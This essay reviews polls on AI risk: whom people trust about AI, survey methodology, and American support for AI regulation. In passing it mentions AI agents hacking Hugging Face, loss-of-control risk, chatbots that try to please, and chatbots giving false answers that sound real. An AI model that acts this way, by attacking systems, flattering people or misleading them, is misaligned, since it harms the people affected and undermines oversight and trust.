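# Public opinion on AI risk: trust in neighbours, trust in experts and support for regulation

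## What is meant by trust in neighbours, trust in experts and support for regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks which usually take human intelligence. Survey researchers have asked the public about it for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Some polls cover the risks of AI, others whom people believe about it, and others the rules people want. Researchers on trust and AI risk want to know whether people who believe a neighbour or a scientist about the dangers of AI end up wanting more regulation or less.

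Many polls have measured support for AI regulation, and a fair number have measured trust in sources of information about AI. Far fewer have measured both trust in neighbours and support for AI regulation in the same people, so most of the evidence on how the two are related is indirect. That evidence is also easy to misread, because "trust", "risk" and "regulation" each have several meanings.

### Three things called trust

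Source trust is the belief that a person or group will tell the truth about a subject. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) measured it with a typical question. The public relations firm asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries how much they trusted thirteen kinds of people to "tell you the truth about generative AI" (AI that produces text, images and the like). Respondents answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

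Institutional trust is confidence that a body, such as a government, agency or company, will handle AI responsibly. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 how much confidence they had in various bodies to "manage the development and use of AI in the best interests of the public". This confidence involves more than believing that a body is honest, since someone can believe everything an agency publishes about AI and still expect it to regulate AI badly.

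General trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Surveys usually measure it by asking respondents to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Pew Research Center's *Methodology* traces this question back through decades of American surveys. The question does not mention AI or any institution.

These attitudes are only loosely related. In *Three forms of trust and their association*, Newton and Zmerli (2011) compared trust in people one knows, trust in people at large (general trust) and trust in political institutions across 22 democracies. Of those with high general trust, 99% also had high trust in people they knew, but only 45% of those who trusted people they knew had high general trust. The correlation between general and political trust was about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect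 one.

"Trust in experts" can mean source trust or institutional trust, depending on the pollster. Experts here are scientists and AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe measured institutional trust by asking about confidence in university researchers to develop AI, while Edelman measured source trust by asking whether scientists tell the truth about it. Edelman also asked separately about scientists who study AI and scientists at companies that help develop it. A poll that combines these two groups can't show whether people trust them differently.

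### Neighbours, friends and "someone like me"

Neighbours are one group of peers, who are people in one's own circle or of one's own kind, such as friends, family, coworkers or "someone like me". Pollsters have no standard question about trust in peers. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans whether they trust all, most, some or none of the people in their neighbourhood. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% trusted all or most of them, down from 52% a decade before.

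A person might trust a neighbour with the house keys but pay no attention to his views on AI. Trust in a neighbour's conduct and trust in his views are probably related, since Silver and colleagues found that people who trust others in general are also more likely to trust information from friends, family and acquaintances. But an answer about one is a poor substitute for an answer about the other.

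Edelman asks whom people trust to tell the truth about AI, but "my neighbours" is not among the options. The nearest are friends and family, "someone like me" and coworkers. The American results ranged from 71% for friends and family to 47% for coworkers, so the choice of item can change a headline figure for "peers" by more than 20 points. "Someone like me" is particularly ambiguous because each respondent decides what the likeness consists of (politics, income, age) and may have a complete stranger in mind. Edelman's 2026 survey, as quoted in DiResta's *Crisis of Trust 2026*, combines "my neighbors, family, and friends" in a single item, so it cannot show trust in neighbours separately.

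Asking whether "most people can be trusted" is not a substitute for asking about trust in neighbours. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* compared answers to that question with answers about trust in specific groups in 51 countries. In 41 of them, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, though how wide a circle people had in mind varied a good deal. Neighbours fall somewhere between family and outsiders. When Newton and Zmerli grouped trust questions by how closely the answers moved together, trust in one's neighbourhood went mostly with trust in family, but also partly with trust in strangers and foreigners.

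### What counts as a risk, and what counts as a rule

Perceived risk is how likely and how serious a person thinks the harms of AI are. Surveys can ask about very different harms. Zhang and Dafoe drew on a list of 13, including fake content online, cyber attacks, surveillance, lost jobs and AI systems that act against their users' values. The last of these is close to what researchers call loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Respondents rated the most extreme harm, a failure of military or infrastructure AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, as less important to manage than systems acting against their users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated it lower because they thought it improbable. This seems right, and it means that a low importance score need not reflect indifference to mass death.

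Researchers often combine several harms into one score. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. On a seven-point scale, the extinction statement averaged 3.86, just under the midpoint, and the one on future generations averaged 5.07. Someone can therefore score high on "perceived risk" while dismissing extinction altogether. Answers also depend on whose harm the question is about. In a May 2023 British poll cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), 64% expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they create, but only 14% worried about their own current job.

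Support for regulation can also mean different things, from wanting labels on AI-made content or safety tests before release to wanting a pause in development or an outright ban. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Someone who wants labels and someone who wants a ban can both strongly agree. Bullock and colleagues separated "softer" measures, which slow development, from "stronger" ones, such as bans on AI smarter than humans and on the data centres that could train it. Even their softer measures go well beyond labels, so "soft regulation" in one study may be stricter than any measure included in another.

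### How to read a poll

A representative sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Pollsters get this match by choosing respondents or by weighting their answers, which means counting some people's answers more heavily to make up for groups that are short of respondents. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by mailing invitations to randomly selected addresses. Edelman, Lundgren and Tallberg, and Bullock and colleagues, who ran most of the AI surveys above, instead filled quotas or targets in online surveys to match the population.

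The margin of error describes how much a result would bounce around if the pollster repeated the same survey many times. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the square root comes to 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. So if the true share is 50%, about 95 of every 100 such polls would land between 46.9% and 53.1%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so a subgroup of 250 people has a margin of 6.2 points. A comparison between two separate samples of 1,000, say two countries, needs a gap of about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

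Edelman prints exactly this 3.1 for each country. (Its methodology page gives the 95% level and its appendix 99%. The number fits 95%; at 99% it would be 4.1.)

The simple formula usually understates the margin of error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, warns that weighting can raise the margin substantially. Pew's March 2025 survey had 9,482 respondents, for which the formula gives 1.0 point, but Pew reports 1.4, about what a simple random sample of 5,000 would give. The formula also assumes random selection, so it has no firm basis for online panels that people volunteer to join. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains that a margin for such samples has to rest on modelling assumptions. The pollster Gary Langer went further in a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), quoting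 AAPOR guidance that reporting a margin of sampling error for them is "misleading". A reader can sensibly treat 3.1 points as the minimum uncertainty in an online poll of 1,000, ignoring gaps of three or four points and taking gaps of twenty seriously.

The margin of error does not include the effect of how a question is asked. Edelman uses a closed list of thirteen sources, meaning that respondents can choose only from those options. The list has no doctor, teacher or member of the clergy, so "most trusted" means most trusted of those thirteen. Wording can matter even more. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 34% of Americans chose "most people can be trusted" over "you can't be too careful". In February 2025, when the alternative was that most people *cannot* be trusted, 55% said most people can be. That 21-point difference is nearly seven times the textbook margin for 1,000 people. It probably has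 little to do with a change in Americans' trust in each other, since each version of the question gives a roughly flat trend over recent years. Comparisons between groups seem to depend less on wording than the levels do, since younger people and people with less education are less trusting on both versions.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose a poll finds that people who trust AI researchers are also more likely to support a pause in AI development. The researchers' warnings may have persuaded them. Or they may already have been worried, and come to trust the researchers because the researchers agreed with them. Education might also increase both trust in scientists and support for a pause, without either affecting the other.

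Regression estimates how one thing varies with another while other factors are held constant. Silver and colleagues found that 24% of adults in American neighbourhoods with very few college graduates said most people can be trusted, against 49% in neighbourhoods with very many. But educated people are more trusting wherever they live, and the 25-point gap fell to 7 points once the researchers compared people alike in education, age, race and other traits. Even the remaining gap may not be caused by the neighbourhood, since trusting people may choose to live in such places, and a regression can only hold constant what has been measured.

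Random assignment deals with this more thoroughly. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to different groups. Because the groups are chosen at random, they are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. To find a messenger effect, the change in belief or policy support caused by who delivers a message, researchers keep the words the same and vary only the speaker.

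Lundgren and Tallberg used both methods in one survey. They showed people pairs of made-up regulatory proposals with varying features, and people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. That is a causal effect of the feature on the choice. They also found that people who see AI as risky support regulation more, but this is a correlation because people's perceptions of risk were not randomly assigned.

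### How trust could change support for rules

A trusted source can change how risky a person thinks AI is, and that can change what rules the person wants. The direction depends on what the source says. A researcher who warns of catastrophe and a friend who finds chatbots harmless and useful would push the same listener in opposite directions. Neither Bullock and colleagues nor Lundgren and Tallberg included trust in friends, neighbours or scientists when they modelled support for regulation, so their results cannot show whether such trust affects support by changing perceived risk.

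Trust in those who build AI can make rules seem unnecessary. People who think companies will take care of safety unprompted may expect a law to add little but cost. Bullock and colleagues expected such trust to lower support for regulation, partly because earlier researchers had found that people who trust the fuel industry are less keen on regulating petrol supply.

Trust in a regulator can increase support for rules by making them seem workable. Bullock and colleagues cite studies in which people with more trust in government more readily accepted environmental taxes and other burdensome policies. But trust may also reduce support, because someone whom a regulator has reassured about a technology may see less need for new rules on it. Zhang and Dafoe note that people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of genetically modified food.

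Trust in other people can lower the demand for rules of any kind, because a person who expects strangers to behave decently has less reason to want the state to police them. Economists have built a formal model on that idea, and Zhang and Dafoe cite supporting evidence, including the finding that distrustful people want more government regulation even where they think the government is corrupt.

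## Whom people believe about AI

Polls differ on whom people trust about AI, and much of the difference comes from what each pollster asked and which answers it offered. Friends and family come first in one poll, university researchers in another, and chatbots rank above politicians in a third set of surveys.

### Friends, scientists and company bosses in five countries

The most direct comparison comes from Edelman's October 2025 poll in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US. Respondents rated thirteen kinds of people separately, so they could trust all of them to tell the truth about generative AI, or none. The table shows the percentage who trusted each kind, for eight of the thirteen.

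| | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 69 | 88 | 60 | 71 | 71 |
| Someone like me | 78 | 87 | 62 | 68 | 68 |
| Scientists or technical experts who study AI | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| Scientists or technical experts at companies that help develop AI | 65 | 87 | 47 | 47 | 43 |
| Journalists who cover technology | 55 | 84 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Government regulators | 44 | not asked | 33 | 36 | 25 |
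| CEOs | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
| Government leaders | 38 | not asked | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| **Lead of friends and family over scientists who study AI (points)** | −3 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 18 |

Americans were 18 points more likely to trust friends and family than scientists who study AI, and Britons were 11 points more likely. The gap was 5 points in Germany and 1 in China, while Brazilians trusted the scientists slightly more. The threshold for a statistically significant difference between two separate samples, about 4.4 points, doesn't quite apply because the same people rated both groups. The threshold would be about 4 points if a person's two answers were unrelated, and lower if people who trust one source tend to trust the other, which they probably do. The German gap is therefore borderline, and the two groups are about level in China and Brazil. People clearly trust friends and family more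 than scientists about AI in only two of the five countries, the US and Britain.

Whether people trust peers more than scientists also depends on which peers the question names. "Someone like me" leads scientists by 15 points in the US, 8 in the UK, 7 in Germany and 6 in Brazil, but on the other item Brazilians trust scientists more.

Levels of trust are harder to compare across countries than differences in trust within one country. In China, at least 80% of respondents trusted each kind of person on the list, including online influencers who focus on technology (84%, against 22% in Germany). Chinese respondents may believe nearly everyone about AI, but they may also give high scores more readily on the nine-point scale.

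People trust scientists less if they work for a company that helps develop AI. The drop is 13 points in the UK, 10 in the US, 8 in Germany and 7 in Brazil. Americans are slightly less likely to believe an AI company's scientist (43%) than a coworker (47%).

Familiarity also seems to increase trust. On this question, 27% of Americans trust CEOs in general, but 50% of employed Americans trust the head of their own organisation. People may likewise trust friends and family more partly because they know them, regardless of their expertise in AI.

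Party matters in the US, mostly for scientists. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) breaks down the American answers from the same poll:

| US, % who trust each on generative AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 70 | 74 | 69 |
| Scientists who study AI | 60 | 53 | 46 |
| My CEO (employees only) | 47 | 46 | 57 |

Democrats and Republicans trust friends and family about equally, but trust in scientists is 14 points lower among Republicans. If the sample split roughly evenly between the parties, each group has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the five countries, trust differs by a similar amount between ordinary staff and executives. Among ordinary staff, 67% trust friends and family and 60% trust scientists, compared with 78% and 76% of executives.

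Trusting a friend to "tell you the truth" about generative AI could mean believing that the friend would not lie, or that the friend knows enough to be right. People can believe the first without the second, since someone who has never used a chatbot can still be honest about it. Edelman's wording leans towards honesty, which probably favours friends. The question also covers generative AI as a whole, so the answers are little evidence of whether people would believe a friend who warned of loss of control, say, or one who dismissed the warning.

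Edelman titled the slide with these results "Speak Through Peers, The Only Consistently Trusted Voices on Gen AI". "Consistently" presumably means scoring at least 60 in all five countries, since Edelman counts 60 or more as trust and 50 to 59 as neutral. Both peer items do so, whereas scientists score below 60 in Germany and the US. German trust in friends and family is exactly 60, so the title would not hold if that score were one point lower.

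"Speak through peers" is also advice, which is what Edelman sells. Its conclusions from the AI poll are about getting people to accept the technology, and one recommendation is to "win through peer influence and personal experience". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Edelman publishes the question and all thirteen results, which is more than many pollsters do. But its headline slide shows only six of the results, and the low scores for company scientists and regulators are in the supplement.

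### Have neighbours gained on scientists?

Edelman's *Innovation in Peril* (2024) found that 74% of people worldwide trusted scientists to tell the truth about innovations, and the same share trusted their peers. Among those who thought innovation was badly managed, 72% trusted peers and 68% trusted scientists. Comparing these results with the 18-point lead that friends and family had over scientists in the United States in 2025 gives only weak evidence that scientists have lost a lot of ground, because the 2024 figures are worldwide and cover innovations in general, while the 2025 figure is about generative AI in one country. Across the five countries in the AI poll, friends and family led by an average of only about 6 points.

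In Edelman's 2026 barometer, by contrast, an average of 76% of people trusted scientists "to do what is right" and 64% trusted their neighbours. The barometer surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, starting as Edelman's AI poll was finishing. The two surveys cover different sets of countries and measure different kinds of trust. They also ask about different peers, and people may well trust friends and family more than neighbours.

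Edelman classes 70% of respondents as "insular", meaning hesitant or unwilling to trust someone with different values, facts, approaches to society's problems or background. Even this group trusted scientists most, at 74%, compared with 61% for neighbours.

Edelman also reports that neighbours, family and friends have gained trust over the past five years, by a net 11 points. DiResta cites the figure as evidence that a turn inward is measurable. Edelman asked people who said that major events had affected their trust (95% of respondents, excluding China) whether they had gained or lost trust in each group as a result, rather than asking the same question five years apart. For neighbours, family and friends, 29% said they had gained trust, 18% said they had lost it, and about half reported neither. People's memory of how their trust has changed is weak evidence of how it did change. The measured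 change is smaller and covers only 2025 to 2026, when trust in neighbours rose 3 points and trust in scientists fell 1 point.

AI may have played a part in these shifts. Edelman (2026) found that 37% of people named the growing use of generative AI among the events that had affected their trust, and the same share named trade wars. But neither survey asked about neighbours and AI together.

### The poll in which researchers come first

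The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm Bryson Gillette ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, a few weeks before Edelman's. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the sources people trusted most for guidance on AI safety were AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody.

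The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% chose researchers or international bodies, while far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders. The 69% combines three separate answers (two kinds of researcher and the international bodies), so it is not comparable with Edelman's 53% for scientists.

Neither account of the survey mentions friends or family among the answers. They were most likely not offered as options, since Americans ranked them first in Edelman's poll the same month. If so, the survey can compare trust in researchers with trust in journalists and companies, but not with trust in friends and family.

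Leaving an option off the list matters more when respondents name the source they trust most than when they rate each source separately, as in Edelman's survey, because people who would have named the missing source have to give another answer. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 would name a friend or relative, 35 a university researcher, 15 a journalist and 10 nobody. If friends and relatives are taken off the list, and half of the 40 switch to the researcher and half to "nobody", researchers rise from 35% to 55% and "nobody" from 10% to 30%, although no one's trust has changed. The real numbers are unknown, but a missing option would tend to inflate both of the survey's main findings (researchers lead, and one in five trust no one).

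The questions are also worded differently. Bryson Gillette asked about "guidance on AI safety", which requires knowledge, so people have good reason to look to a specialist. A person could sensibly tell Edelman that her sister is honest about AI and tell Bryson Gillette that she would go to a university for advice.

Like Edelman, the institute has a stake in the result. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces the institute's campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. It cites a new poll to argue that superintelligence lacks that support now. An organisation with that aim benefits from showing that the public looks to independent researchers and distrusts the companies. In both cases, the interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions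 and the summary of the answers than the counts.

### Who trusts nobody

One in five respondents trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette found that this share was highest among people who have never used AI (35%), followed by people who say they know nothing about AI (31%), Republican women (31%), people very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%), conservatives (29%) and rural residents (29%). These groups overlap, and the firm did not separate their effects, so the rural figure may be high only because rural Americans are more often conservative.

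Unfamiliarity explains only part of this. Someone who has never used AI may have no view on who understands it, but Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what current AI can do, and 26% of the best scorers trusted nobody, somewhat more than in the whole sample. The worst scorers were more trusting in one respect, since they trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as researchers at non-profits. Knowing more about AI seems to make people choosier about whom they believe, and some end up trusting no one.

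### When the list has friends but no scientists

The results of a poll by the research company Morning Consult were nearly the opposite of the institute's. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes the survey, which asked 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026 who can be trusted to use AI responsibly. Each score is the share who say a person or organisation can be trusted minus the share who say they can't. Only three scores were positive: oneself (+16), family members (+7) and friends (+5). Healthcare providers scored −1, schools and universities −3, AI companies −14 and the federal government −28. The list did not include scientists, and schools and universities are a poor substitute for them.

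As in Edelman's ranking, people's own circle comes out on top, but the scores are much lower. If everyone had given a definite answer, +5 would mean that about 52% trusted their friends to use AI responsibly and 48% did not. Edelman's 71% was for trust to tell the truth about AI. Americans apparently trust their friends more to be honest about AI than to use it responsibly, which fits the idea that trust in friends on this subject is mostly trust in their honesty.

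Unlike the other polls, Laughlin's report covers whether people believe what AI companies say about risk. Respondents could agree or disagree with a series of statements about American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. Even the most popular positive statement got only 31%, so the low figures partly reflect people with no opinion. Still, about two and a half times as many people agreed that the companies downplay concerns about risks as agreed that they are upfront about them.

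*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) had respondents rate AI chatbots, subject experts, friends and family, search engines, newspapers and television, and social media on one scale. It comes close to the ideal poll on whom people believe about AI, but the six subjects it covered (climate change, elections, health, legal matters, personal relationships and public services) did not include AI.

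### Where people get their information

People do not always get information about AI from the sources they trust most. In Bryson Gillette's survey, Americans most often got it from social media, traditional news media and science communicators, but social media was not among the four sources they trusted most for guidance. Edelman's American results fit this pattern, with 27% trusting technology influencers to tell the truth about generative AI, no more than the share who trust CEOs.

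The same thing happens with money. *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Korea Times, reports on a Gallup survey of 5,075 Americans aged 21 and over. About eight in ten had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only a third of those who had sought advice in the past year went to one, while 73% did their own research online. The article points to cost, since a professional may be expensive while searching online or asking a relative is nearly free. University researchers are at an even greater disadvantage than financial advisers because most people will never meet one, while posts about AI appear in people's feeds without their asking.

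So when people do hear a researcher's views on AI, they mostly hear them at second hand, through a news story, a video or a friend who saw the video. This blurs the contrast between trusting peers and trusting experts. A friend may be passing on a researcher's warning, or a garbled version of it, and a high score for friends gives no clue which. None of these polls asked respondents where their friends learned about AI. (Whether the same message works better from a friend than from a scientist is a question for experiments.)

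Media coverage may also matter less than is usually claimed. Edelman asked what would make people more enthusiastic about using generative AI. Of thirteen possible changes, hearing fewer media stories about "AI nightmare scenarios" came last in all five countries, chosen by 38% in the US. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that alarming coverage is the main thing holding them back.

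### Chatbots as a trusted source

The Collective Intelligence Project runs repeated online surveys about AI in about 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in a round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Because these were two separate questions, the share who trust a chatbot but not elected officials is probably below 58%. It could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked for a direct comparison. In its *How the World Lives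 with AI*, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

The Collective Intelligence Project's figure for trust in chatbots also varies, from 50% in one of its articles to 55% in its index and 58% in that one round. Each round surveys roughly 1,000 people across 70 countries, or about 15 per country, which is far too few to compare countries.

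Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls comparing chatbots with politicians a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison, which seems fair. A chatbot answers one person at a time and generally tries to please, while an elected official has to disappoint some people to serve others. The ranking also depends on who was on the list. The project says that only doctors and research institutions ranked above chatbots, but friends and family were not listed and would surely have ranked above them too.

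People consistently trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. About 55% trust chatbots and 34% trust AI companies, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people drew this distinction in three separate rounds. The gap could matter for opinion on AI risk, because someone who distrusts an AI company may still ask its chatbot whether AI is dangerous.

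People who trust a chatbot to act in their interests do not seem to believe everything it produces. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 49% agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 26% agreed that it can tell true from false, and 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Similarly, 81% of respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) had encountered false or inaccurate chatbot answers in the previous 30 days, though only 19% said this happened quite often or very often.

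### Do people who trust scientists see more risk?

If trust in scientists affected support for regulation by making AI look more dangerous, people who trust scientists more should see more risk. The survey by Eom and colleagues is a rough test of this. They sorted respondents by how much authority they grant to science, measured by trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology do good.

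| Authority granted to science | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI very or extremely beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% |

People who score high on a scale of regard for science are twice as likely as others to expect great benefits from AI, and about as likely to see great risks. The link with benefits is partly due to the scale itself, which includes a belief that technology does good. The lack of a clear link with risk is harder to dismiss, but the scale covers science in general, and trust in the researchers who warn about AI might relate differently to perceived risk.

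Comparisons between parties also give no sign that people who trust scientists less worry less about AI. Republicans were 14 points less likely than Democrats to trust AI scientists in Edelman's poll, yet in the same month Eom and colleagues found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought AI very or extremely risky for society. However, comparisons between whole groups can hide relationships among individuals.

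Distrust of everyone may be more closely tied to caution about AI. Bryson Gillette found that the adults most likely to trust nobody for guidance were those who think that AI as capable as human experts should never be built, or should not be built until developers can show it is safe and controllable. These people could distrust every source because they are worried about AI, or they could be worried about AI because they are suspicious in general.

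Edelman's published results do not show whether trust in peers goes with support for regulation. Its regression on enthusiasm for AI includes trust in AI but not trust in friends, scientists or any other source. A slide on American politics is labelled "Government mandates on AI appeal across political affiliation", but Edelman had asked whether certain measures, such as making employers retrain workers displaced by AI, would make people more enthusiastic about using AI. Someone can favour such a law without wanting to use AI. Edelman asked the same people about their trust in friends and scientists and about these measures, so it could check whether those who believe their friends over scientists answer differently about the measures, but its report does not include that comparison.

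## How much regulation people want, and whom they trust to do it

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and about two-thirds doubt that their government can regulate it effectively. Pollsters measured both views several times in 2026, nearly always in separate surveys. How far the two views conflict depends on what people have in mind when they answer.

### How many people want more rules

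The most direct question comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, an American polling group that also publishes advice on political messaging, asked in early October 2026 whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI, and 66% wanted more while 12% wanted less. Even among people who love the technology, 57% wanted more. The overall share wanting more was 60% in December 2025. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the six-point rise is only slightly more than chance could produce.

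The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Of these, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

Views on the pace of AI have been about as steady. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 63% of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September the figure was 64% of 2,140 adults, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a summary of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. (Pew Research Center, which ran the February survey, offered a "not sure" answer that 16% chose, so the match is looser than it looks.)

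Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a spate of security breaches between those two surveys, including a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. Since the Annenberg and Pew figures were already this high in early spring, the breaches can't have created most of the demand for regulation.

Other polls give different figures for the share who think AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports only half of voters in September, while YouGov (2026) found 71% of Americans in early May. That gap is much wider than sampling error, which is a reason to trust "a clear majority" more than any single number.

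### Standards, a slowdown, a pause or a ban

Support depends a lot on the measure. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is useful here because it put several measures to the same 1,202 American adults, between 24 and 27 September:

- 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the US to establish guardrails for AI.
- 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it.
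- 47% wanted American companies to slow down so that safety can be evaluated, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until it has been.

The other two answers to the question about pace were to keep the current speed (14%) and to go faster (5%), according to the news site El Balad, which covered the poll in Arabic.

The 91% is the least informative of these results because "guardrails" is as vague as "regulation". The 86% is more informative because the question names a requirement and a consequence.

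The 30% figure is for a pause, which is much more popular than a ban. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults by the pollster YouGov on 16–18 September, most people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. The two surveys were only about a week apart, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Quinnipiac's option was to pause only "powerful" systems until their safety had been evaluated, while stopping AI completely would mean giving up the medical and scientific advances that CBS's respondents hoped for.

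Two days after Quinnipiac finished interviewing, President Trump announced an agreement with technology executives on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties. The deal includes the independent assessments that 86% supported but does not require them. Respondents answered before the deal existed, so it is unknown whether they would accept it. In Navigator's October poll, 66% wanted more regulation, which suggests that the deal did not satisfy most people, though many may never have heard of it.

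### How far the parties differ

Majorities of both parties want more caution on AI, but the size of the gap between them varies.

| % who agree | Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77 | 72 | 53 | 24 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71 | 59 | 66 | 5 |
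| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76 | not given | 54 | 22 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 74 | 56 | 61 | 13 |

Annenberg's question probably widens the gap, because a Republican who agrees that the government has done too little is criticising a Republican administration. The same person can ask for more rules in answer to Navigator's question without blaming anyone.

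The jump from 5 points to 22 on the pace of AI is harder to explain. Republicans may have become more relaxed over the summer as Trump argued against slowing down, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans. Finding out would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

The partisan gap over whether AI should be regulated is small by the standards of American politics. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election to Trump, would have done a better job than he has in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it is several times larger than any gap in the table. Democrats and Republicans disagree far more about which politician would handle AI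 better than about whether there should be rules.

### Whom people would trust to regulate

Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the options, close to the one in five who trust nobody for guidance on AI safety.

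A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 produced a very different ranking. In it, 28% thought the technology industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The margin of error was three points either way, so the top three are practically tied.

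A larger share of people chose the industry when they could name only one body than when they could name three, although the formats alone would produce the opposite. The likely reason is that the Fox poll didn't offer independent experts or a specialist agency as answers. Someone who wants technically competent people in charge might well choose the industry over Congress, the states and the president. If so, much of the industry's 28% came from people who wanted expertise and would choose an expert body with no commercial interest if the list offered one.

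A government body can also be popular if it sounds removed from party politics. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In Navigator's poll, 33% picked a new federal agency. Part of the difference must come from the question format, because Navigator's respondents could choose only three bodies. But the word "bipartisan" also appeals to people who distrust both parties.

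### Confidence in government at home and abroad

Americans are much less enthusiastic when asked about the government as it is. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fox News put the figure at 63% of registered voters in January 2026 and noted little change since 2023. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of respondents to a May survey thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use.

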